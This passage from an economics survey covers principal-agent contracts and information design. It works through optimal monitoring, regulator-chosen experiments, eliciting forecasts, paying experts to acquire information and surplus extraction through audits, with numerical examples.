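Square-root utility has a γ of exactly 1/2. Suppose the worker's effort cost is a², the target is a = 1 and the minimum wage is zero. The firm can stop watching when the process is 1.5 above its expected path or 1.33 below it, and pay a bonus of 8.03 in the first case. The worker gets the bonus 47 per cent of the time, and the firm spends on average 3.78 on wages and 2 on watching. If the firm moves the limits to 10 above and 0.2 below, a bonus of 104 satisfies the local condition and the total cost falls from 5.78 to 4.04. But the worker would then get the bonus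 only 2 per cent of the time. His expected utility from it would be 0.2, which is less than his effort cost of 1, so he would not work.

For agents with γ above 1/2, and for the other qualifying utility functions, the local condition is enough if the cost of effort is sufficiently convex. In simulations with γ = 0.7 and a marginal cost of a^κ, it was enough when κ was at least 5.

The single bonus arises because the principal can stop watching at any moment. If she had to fix the watching time in advance, the score would follow a normal distribution and every score above some level would earn a different wage. The single-bonus result also holds for a broad class of convex costs, not only for a cost equal to the variance. If the principal starts with a free signal, such as reported profits, she watches the agent only when that signal is neither very good nor very bad. The resulting pay scheme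 resembles a typical executive incentive plan.

In the simulations, when watching costs more, the principal buys less information and pays a larger bonus more often, but her total spending on information rises. When her target is more ambitious, she watches for longer and pays a larger bonus.

*Optimal Monitoring Design* describes a single evaluation. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) considers an ongoing relationship in which the principal cannot use pay, such as a medical board overseeing a physician. If the board never tolerates shirking, it looks only for bad news, which arrives at random moments and leads to dismissal. The longer it goes without bad news, the less often but more thoroughly it checks. If the board can tolerate some shirking, the physician first goes through a trial period with this kind of monitoring. After that, the board also looks for good news, which earns him tenure.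 *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) adds an agent who can reshape the evidence while the principal decides what to look for and how intensively.

With several agents, the principal can also use what they observe about each other. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) splits the principal's problem into choosing whose signals to use in evaluating each agent and then setting pay. If contracts must implement effort robustly, she loses nothing by using a hierarchy, in which only the principal and agents in higher layers monitor each agent.

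### When someone else designs the measure

A regulator may decide what an employer can record about workers, and its goals may differ from the employer's. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues ask which outcomes a regulator can bring about by choosing only the experiment. The regulator chooses an experiment whose states are the agent's actions, the principal then offers the contract that is best for her, and the agent responds.

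Suppose a risk-neutral worker has four options, and the firm cannot fine him:

| Action | Cost to the worker | Value to the firm | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady work | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tinkering | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All-out work | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Whatever the regulator does, the firm can pay a flat wage of zero and get 1 from an idle worker, and the worker can refuse any job that leaves him below zero. Babichenko and colleagues prove that these are the only limits. Let r_a be the value of action a to the principal and c_a its cost to the agent, and let action 1 be the cheapest. The regulator can implement action a with a payoff of x for the principal and y for the agent if and only if

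```
x + y  =  r_a − c_a ,      x  ≥  max { r_1 − c_1 , 0 } ,      y  ≥  0
```

An action is therefore implementable exactly when its surplus is nonnegative and at least as large as that of the lowest-cost action. In the example, the regulator can get the worker to do anything except tinker. To get all-out work, it can allow a test that the worker passes only if he goes all out. The firm then pays 3 for a pass and keeps 2. The firm would prefer steady work, but it can't distinguish that from idling.

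A noisy test can raise the worker's rent. Suppose he always passes if he works steadily or does anything more costly, and passes with probability p if he idles. The firm has to offer a bonus of 1/(1 − p) to get steady work, which leaves the worker with p/(1 − p) after his effort cost:

| Chance that an idle worker passes | Bonus | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
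| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4/5 | none | 0 | 1 |

When the worker works steadily, the surplus is 3 for every p, so noise only moves money from the firm to him. He does best with the noisiest test under which the firm still wants him to work. At p = 4/5, the firm would need to pay a bonus of 5 to get him to work, which is more than his work is worth, so it pays nothing and he idles. The worker in the project example also gains from noise, since his rent is lowest when the firm sees the state.

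If the firm can fine the worker, the regulator can implement the same actions, but the worker's payoff is always zero, because fines let the firm take away his rent.

Risk aversion allows more outcomes, because noise can destroy surplus as well as redistribute it. Babichenko and colleagues find that the payoffs no longer have to add up to a fixed sum. Suppose the agent's utility from money is u, and the principal's payoff x is at least what the principal could get from the cheapest action with a flat wage. The regulator can then implement action a with any agent payoff y between 0 and u(r_a − x) − c_a. This requires that u(t)/t fall to zero as t grows.

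Suppose the worker has square-root utility and passes half the time if he works steadily and never if he idles. The firm pays him 4 for a pass, so his expected utility from pay is 1, which equals his cost of effort. The firm's payoff is 2 and the worker's is 0. A test that identified steady work without error would give the firm 3 and leave the worker no worse off. Even if the firm could fine the worker, the regulator could still impose such losses on the firm.

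A regulator may be limited in how much noise it can add. Suppose the actions are ordered by cost, and each can produce only signals at most d places away from itself. An action is then implementable only if it creates at least as much surplus as the lowest-surplus action in every run of 2d + 1 neighbouring actions. When d = 0, the principal sees the action, and only the action with the largest surplus is implementable. If the regulator instead faces upper bounds on the probability of each signal after each action, deciding whether a given action is implementable is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

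### When the agent runs the experiment

So far the agent's work has been separate from the information about it. But the work of consultants, examiners and laboratory staff is to produce information, and the principal cannot always check how they produced it. Perez-Richet, Vigier and Bizzotto (2019), in *Information Design with Agency*, study a principal who designs a new procedure for gathering information and wants an agent to use it in place of an old one. Switching costs the agent c. The principal sees only the resulting message, so his pay can depend only on that, and payments cannot be negative.

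In their example, a transport ministry must decide whether to build. Building is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a correct decision is worth 1. A consultant's old model recommends building half the time and is right little more than half the time. A perfect model would also recommend building half the time, so the consultant would expect the same pay from either model under any payment scheme and would not switch if switching were costly.

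The ministry has to make the new model's recommendations less accurate so that it can tell which model he used. The best design always recommends building when that is right, and sometimes when it is wrong, so that the overall probability of "build" is p > 1/2. The ministry pays the consultant only when he recommends building. The likelihood ratio of that message is p divided by 1/2, so the formula for the cost of a bonus gives an expected payment of c × 2p/(2p − 1). The ministry's payoff is

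```
(3/2 − p)   −   c   −   c / (2p − 1)
```

The first term is the probability of a correct decision, and the last term is the consultant's rent. Both fall as the bias grows. The ministry's payoff is highest at p = 1/2 + √(c/2). If c = 0.02, the new model recommends building 60 per cent of the time, and the ministry decides correctly 90 per cent of the time and pays 0.12 on average. If c is above about 0.086, the ministry does better to keep the old model.

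If the ministry could fine the consultant, even the slightest bias would be enough for it to pay only c. Perez-Richet and colleagues show that, without limited liability, this holds for any procedure whose messages are distributed differently from the old one's.

Bizzotto, Perez-Richet and Vigier (2020), in a later version of *Information Design with Agency*, solve the general problem. The principal should pay after only one message, the one that is rarest under the old procedure. If that message has probability φ under the old procedure and p under the new one, the agent's rent is cφ/(p − φ). Suppose the old model had also produced the message "postpone" one time in twenty. The ministry could use "postpone" to mean "build" in the new model, which could then be perfectly accurate at an expected payment of 0.022, again with c = 0.02. In practice, words have customary meanings, and Bizzotto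 and colleagues extend the solution to cases in which the principal must keep them.

As the switching cost rises, the principal accepts a less useful procedure to make the agent's choice easier to detect. At a high enough cost, the best new procedure always produces the same message, so it gives no information about the state, and the principal would do at least as well by keeping the old procedure.

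The same pressure can make information more accurate if the principal wants to persuade someone else. Suppose a municipality commissions the study for the ministry and wants to build whether or not building is right. The probability that building is right is 20 per cent, and the ministry builds if it is at least 50 per cent sure. With no agency problem, the study would recommend building 40 per cent of the time, because the ministry would not follow the recommendation if it were made more often. To pay the consultant less, the municipality makes "do not build" more frequent by cutting recommendations to build when building is wrong. Over a range of switching costs, it cuts all of them, so the study reveals whether building is right and the ministry gains.

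In this model, the consultant has only two choices. *Brave New Data* (2026) considers an expert who also decides how hard to search and what to look for, and who can prove a finding with a certificate. When the cost of searching is low, the best contract pays equally for a certificate of either state. When the cost is high, it pays for only one of them, even if the problem is symmetric between the two states. In *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026), the principal can both invest in precision herself and induce hidden effort from the agent. Whether she should produce any information depends on the joint cost of precision and effort, and if she produces none, her disclosure policy has no effect on payoffs.

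## Paying for reports: elicitation, information acquisition and screening

In most of the problems so far, the agent's work changes the odds of the states. A forecaster cannot change these odds, but a principal can still pay him according to how well his report fits evidence she collects herself. For example, a regulator might ask a drug company what share of patients a new drug helps, and then run its own small trial.

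A contract in such a problem has a list of payments t_r for each report r the agent can make. Report r gives him the state-dependent utility x_r = E t_r, where E is now the principal's evidence about the state. If he is risk neutral and assigns probabilities p to the states, he makes the report with the highest expected utility p · x_r. The principal therefore chooses a menu of state-dependent utilities, all from the same feasible set.

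### Which beliefs a contract can elicit

Azrieli and colleagues take the agent's beliefs as given and ask what the principal can get him to reveal. His expected payment equals (pE) · t_r, where pE lists the probabilities he assigns to the realizations of E. Two agents with different beliefs about the state but the same forecast of the signal therefore rank all reports the same way, and the principal cannot distinguish them with any contract. She can always elicit the forecast.

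Suppose the regulator tests the drug on one patient, and let y be 1 if the patient improves and 0 otherwise. If the company reports μ, it receives 1 − (μ − y)². The company does best by reporting its average estimate of the share of patients the drug helps, and the regulator can elicit nothing more with one patient. With two patients, the probability that both improve is the square of the actual share. The regulator can then also elicit the company's average estimate of the square, and so the variance, which measures how unsure the company is. No finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or the most likely value.

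To see the connection with hidden actions, suppose a mechanic examines the machine but cannot change its condition. With inspection F, the owner can elicit his probability that it runs. With inspection H, which the machine passes with probability 0.4 if it does not run, 0.5 if it runs badly and 0.6 if it runs well, she can elicit only his probability of "badly" plus twice his probability of "well". One mechanic may be sure that the machine runs badly, and another may think it equally likely not to run or to run well. Both give it a probability of 0.5 of passing H, so the owner cannot tell them apart with any contract based on H.

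H failed to deter the technician's risky repair for the same reason. The column space of E determines which differences in beliefs the owner can detect, as it did for changes in the odds of the states. One experiment can therefore elicit everything another can if and only if it ranks above the other in the column space order.

The same reasoning explains why the most likely state is hard to elicit. If the machine's three states start out equally likely, moving a little probability from the outer states to "badly" makes it the most likely state, and moving a little the other way makes it the least likely. The two resulting beliefs are indistinguishable under H. The argument works for any experiment that leaves some pair of beliefs indistinguishable, so with finitely many states, an experiment elicits the most likely state only if it elicits the whole belief.

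Sometimes a single observation is enough to elicit an agent's whole belief. Suppose an analyst estimates how many tanks an enemy has built, the tanks carry serial numbers starting from 1, and the principal later captures one at random. For any number m, she can pay him 1 if the serial number is at most m, charge him m if it is m + 1, and pay nothing otherwise. If there are at most m tanks, he gets 1 for certain. If there are θ > m tanks, he expects to gain m/θ from the first payment and lose m/θ on the second. His expected payment is therefore his probability that there are at most m tanks. The principal can elicit his whole belief by combining such payments for every m.

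With more data, the principal can ask for more, but she cannot punish a false report more severely unless she also changes what honest reports earn. Suppose the regulator pays 2μy − μ², so that an honest company whose average estimate is 0.6 expects 0.36. If it reports 0.8 instead, it loses 0.04. With ten patients and the same pay for honest reports, it would still lose 0.04. The expected payment from any report is linear in the company's belief and cannot exceed what an honest company with that belief earns. The graph of this payment must therefore touch the curve of honest payoffs at the reported belief without crossing it, so the curve determines the graph's slope and hence the loss from a false report.

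These results allow payments of any size. Azrieli and colleagues also ask when a principal with E can reproduce every contract based on E', so that each report earns the same expected payment under every belief. With unrestricted payments, the condition is again that E ranks at least as high as E' in the column space order. The cone order replaces it if payments cannot be negative, and the zonotope order if they must lie between two bounds. The bounded case covers scores on a fixed scale and contracts that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Experimenters use such chances because any agent who maximizes expected utility then has the same incentive to be honest, whatever his attitude to risk.

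### Paying an expert to learn

An expert often has to do costly work before he has anything to report. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia considers a principal who wants a risk-neutral expert to run a particular experiment. She sees neither the experiment he runs nor its result, and she cannot make his pay depend on the state. His pay, which cannot be negative, depends on his report and on the realization of the principal's own experiment E. For instance, a firm may hire a consultant to predict a product's profitability, which will take years to emerge, and pay him according to early sales. Given the state, the expert's result tells him nothing more about the realization of E.

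Each result of the expert's experiment gives him a belief. In Xia's main case, each belief μ has a cost c(μ), and the cost of an experiment is the average of c(μ) over the beliefs it leads to. Since c is convex, a more informative experiment costs at least as much as a less informative one. The expected fall in entropy, which measured the cost of information in the previous section, has this form.

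The expert's beliefs must average to the prior, so he cannot move one of them without moving another in the opposite direction. Let ∇_k list the marginal costs, state by state, at the belief that leads to report k. A small shift d in that belief, offset by a shift in the belief that leads to report j, changes his cost in proportion to d · (∇_k − ∇_j) and his expected pay in proportion to d · (x_k − x_j). He has no reason to deviate if the two always balance, which requires

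```
x_k  =  ∇_k  +  λ        for every report k
```

Here λ is any list with one entry per state that is the same for every report. The principal can find such payments if and only if ∇_k − ∇_j lies in the column space of E for every pair of reports. Xia proves that this condition is sufficient, and that it is also necessary if the marginal cost of ruling out a state completely is infinite.

The flexible jobs described earlier had a similar condition, x = c + k(1, ..., 1), but the principal could choose only the number k. A worker responds to differences in his pay between states because he changes the odds of those states, whereas a consultant responds only to differences in pay between his reports.

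Suppose the machine's three states are equally likely and the mechanic's cost is half a unit per bit of expected reduction in entropy. The owner wants him to run a test that reports "good" with probability 0.2 if the machine does not run, 0.5 if it runs badly and 0.8 if it runs well. The marginal costs at the two reports then differ by half the base-2 logarithm of the odds of "good", which is −1 if the machine does not run, 0 if it runs badly and 1 if it runs well. The middle number is the average of the other two, so H can induce the test. To do this, the owner pays the mechanic 5 if he reports "good" and the machine passes H, or if he reports "bad" and it fails. F cannot induce the test, because the numbers for "badly" and "well" differ. If the probabilities of "good" were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, F could induce the test and H could not.

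Xia shows that every contract that gives the expert the right incentives has the form

```
t_k  =  (incentive part for report k)  +  Z  +  W_k
```

The incentive part makes the expert's pay depend on his report in the way his marginal costs require. The bonus Z depends on the realization of E but not on the report. Each W_k is a side bet on that realization with an expected value of zero in every state, so nothing he learns about the state makes it more or less attractive. If the principal could fine the expert, she could lower Z until he earned only his cost. Under limited liability, she lowers it until, for each realization, at least one report pays him nothing.

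According to Xia, when E has full row rank there are no side bets, and the contract without them is the only optimal one. E2, the firm's measure with a blank result, is a counterexample. It has full row rank, but a bet that pays 1 after either verdict and loses 1 after a blank is worth zero in both states. Suppose the target requires a correct report to earn 2 more than an incorrect one in the left state and 1 more in the right state. Without side bets, the cheapest contract pays 5.33 after L and 0.67 after a blank if the expert reports "left", and 4.67 after R if he reports "right". The firm could instead pay 6 after L for "left" and 4 after R for "right". This gives the same incentives, but the expected pay of an expert who always makes the wrong report falls from 0.47 to 0.40 in the left state and from 0.87 to 0.60 in the right state. Side bets are impossible only if no column of E is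 a combination of the others.

### Why the cone order asks for too much

If E ranks above E' in the cone order, the principal can match every x_k with non-negative payments, so the same learning never costs her more with E. Xia shows that the converse fails. Suppose the firm hires a consultant to predict whether a project will turn out left or right, and nobody's effort affects the outcome. The firm can pay on E1 or on a new measure, E4:

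```
              L    R                     L    R
left    E1 = 0.7  0.3             E4 =  0.5  0.5
right        0.3  0.7                   0.2  0.8
```

Neither the Blackwell order nor the cone order ranks E1 and E4. An R is stronger evidence of the right state under E1, but an L is slightly stronger evidence of the left state under E4. An L is 2.5 times as likely in the left state as in the right under E4, compared with 2.33 times under E1. A firm that wanted a worker to make the project turn out left, with the mirror image of the earlier effort costs, would pay 3.33 with E4 and 3.5 with E1.

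The firm pays the consultant t_L if he reports "left" and the measure shows L, t_R if he reports "right" and it shows R, and nothing otherwise. Under E1, his expected pay is

```
                     reports "left"     reports "right"
state is left           0.7 t_L             0.3 t_R
state is right          0.3 t_L             0.7 t_R
```

In each state, the incentive is the difference between what the agent earns from a correct report and from an incorrect one. What he earns from an incorrect report is a rent, because he could collect it without knowing the state. Suppose the firm wants an incentive of 1 in the left state and none in the right. It needs 0.7 t_L − 0.3 t_R = 1 and 0.7 t_R = 0.3 t_L, so it sets t_L = 1.75 and t_R = 0.75. The rent is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 in the left state and 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525 in the right.

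| Incentive | Rents under E1 (left, right) | Rents under E4 (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the left state, 0 in the right | 0.225, 0.525 | 0.333, 0.533 |
| 0 in the left state, 1 in the right | 0.525, 0.225 | 0.833, 0.333 |

Any other pair of incentives is a combination of these two, and the rents add up in the same way, so E1 costs less for any cost function, prior and target. E4's advantage after L does not help, because the firm cannot pay for "left" reports alone. A consultant paid only for "left" reports would earn something by reporting "left" in the right state too, and the firm has to offset this by also paying for "right" reports. Those payments rely on R as evidence, and R is weak evidence under E4.

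For two states and two realizations, Xia gives an exact condition. Let ℓ_L and ℓ_R be the probabilities of L and R in the right state divided by their probabilities in the left state. One measure costs no more than another for every consultant if and only if both of the following are at least as large:

| Difference | E1 | E4 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_R − ℓ_L | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| 1/ℓ_L − 1/ℓ_R | 1.90 | 1.88 |

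These differences measure how much incentive the firm gets per unit of rent. The larger rent in each cell of the previous table is the reciprocal of one of these differences, such as 1/1.20 = 0.833. The smaller rent is 1/(ℓ_R/ℓ_L − 1), which is always lower for a measure for which both differences are larger.

Suppose left and right are equally likely, the consultant's cost is again half a unit per bit, and the firm wants a prediction that is correct 80 per cent of the time. His cost is then 0.14, and the required incentive is 1 in each state.

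| Measure | Payment for "left" confirmed by L | Payment for "right" confirmed by R | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.55 |
| E4 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| E2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| State observed | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

E2 ranks above E1 in the cone order, so it must be at least as cheap here as well.

Most earlier work on hired experts considered the case in the last row. In *Buying Opinions* (2022), for example, the expert's evidence is not contractible but the true state is. *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) shows how a principal who sees the state can use the fact that a bonus tied only to the state does not affect learning. In their example, an adviser chooses between a safe asset, which always returns 5, and a risky one, which returns 10 if its price rises and 0 if it falls. Suppose the investor pays the adviser a tenth of the return.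 If the price rises, the adviser gets at least 0.5 whichever asset he chose, so the investor can deduct 0.5 in that state. The adviser then gets 0.5 for the better choice and nothing for the worse one, and his incentive to learn is unchanged.

An investor with only a noisy signal cannot limit such a deduction to cases where the price rises. The deduction has to depend on the signal's realization, and each payment has to stay non-negative. E therefore affects the size of the rent even when payments based on it can provide every incentive.

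### Screening agents who already know something

A consultant in Xia's model has no private information when he signs the contract, but some agents do, such as a contractor who knows whether a job will be easy or hard. Suppose an easy job costs the contractor 2, a hard job costs him 6, the two are equally likely, and an agency wants the work done in either case. If the agency pays a flat price, it has to pay 6, and a contractor with an easy job makes a profit of 4.

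The agency can reduce this rent by auditing the job afterwards. Suppose the audit has the same probabilities as E1, with L more likely if the job is easy and R more likely if it is hard. The agency offers 2 for an easy job. For a hard job, it offers 6 plus a side bet in which the contractor loses 7 after L and gains 3 after R. If the job is hard, the bet is worth 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0. If the job is easy, it is worth 0.7 × (−7) + 0.3 × 3 = −4, which cancels his gain from calling it hard. The agency pays 4 on average, the same as if it knew his costs.

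Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, apply this idea to the sale of a single object. The bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks, so the other bids can serve as the audit. The paper completely characterizes the conditions under which the seller, by attaching suitable lotteries to the bids, earns as much on average as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

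This result does not depend on the quality of the signal. If the agency's audit were right only 51 per cent of the time, the contractor would lose 102 on the side bet after L and gain 98 after R. The bet's expected value would still be zero for a hard job and −4 for an easy one, and the agency would still pay 4 on average.

The argument requires that no type's belief is a mixture of other types' beliefs. Suppose a third contractor thinks his job is equally likely to be easy or hard, and it costs him 5 because he has to prepare for both. Any contract that covers his cost must have expected payments in the two states that add up to at least 10, while the other two contractors' costs add up to 8. At least one of them can therefore profit by choosing the third contractor's contract, even if the audit is perfect. Azrieli and colleagues point out that the condition fails for the analysts in their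 model, who may have any degree of uncertainty about the state. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the claim that full extraction is possible in almost all models with a fixed number of types also depends on the family of priors being nonconvex.

Full extraction may also fail if the principal cannot impose large fines. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) attributes to Robert a proof that it fails under limited liability or risk aversion, and adds that it fails if bidders' payments depend on the bids alone. The agency's expected payment under different limits is as follows:

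| Audit | Unlimited fines | No fines | No fines, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 51 per cent of the time | 4 | 5.88 | 5.92 |
| E1 | 4 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| E2 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| E3 | 4 | 4 | 4.17 |

With E2 and no cap, the agency can pay 15 for a hard job after R and nothing otherwise. A contractor with an easy job would expect 1.5 from this offer, so he accepts 2 for an easy job. With a cap of 10, the agency must also pay 4 after a blank. A contractor who calls an easy job hard would then expect 3, so the agency must pay 3 for an easy job. The cap does not affect E1, which never requires a payment above 8.57. E3, whose zonotope contains those of the other three, costs no more than they do in any column.

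Chen proves a general version of this ranking. An agent with a private belief about the state makes a report, the principal chooses among several alternatives, and a signal about the state may then appear. Payments must lie between two bounds, and the principal may be risk averse. Experiment A gives the principal at least as high an expected payoff as experiment B in every such problem, when she uses the best mechanism for each, if and only if A ranks above B in the zonotope order. For any rule linking reports to alternatives, the higher-ranked experiment gives her a wider choice of expected payments in each state and deters false reports at a lower cost to her. Chen notes that earlier work usually allowed unlimited penalties, so this comparison did not arise.

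The levels of the payments matter here, not only how they differ across reports, because the agent already has private information when he signs. The payments for a hard job must average at least 6 if the job really is hard, so the agency cannot shift them freely as the firm shifted the consultant's bonus.

Chen applies the theorem to an investor who funds an entrepreneur of unknown quality and pays according to the project's later performance. The signal exists only if the investor funds the project. A disclosure or accounting system that ranks higher in the zonotope order gives the investor a higher expected payoff from every investment opportunity of this kind. If the investor does not know how entrepreneurs' quality is distributed, a higher-ranked system also gives a higher guaranteed payoff.
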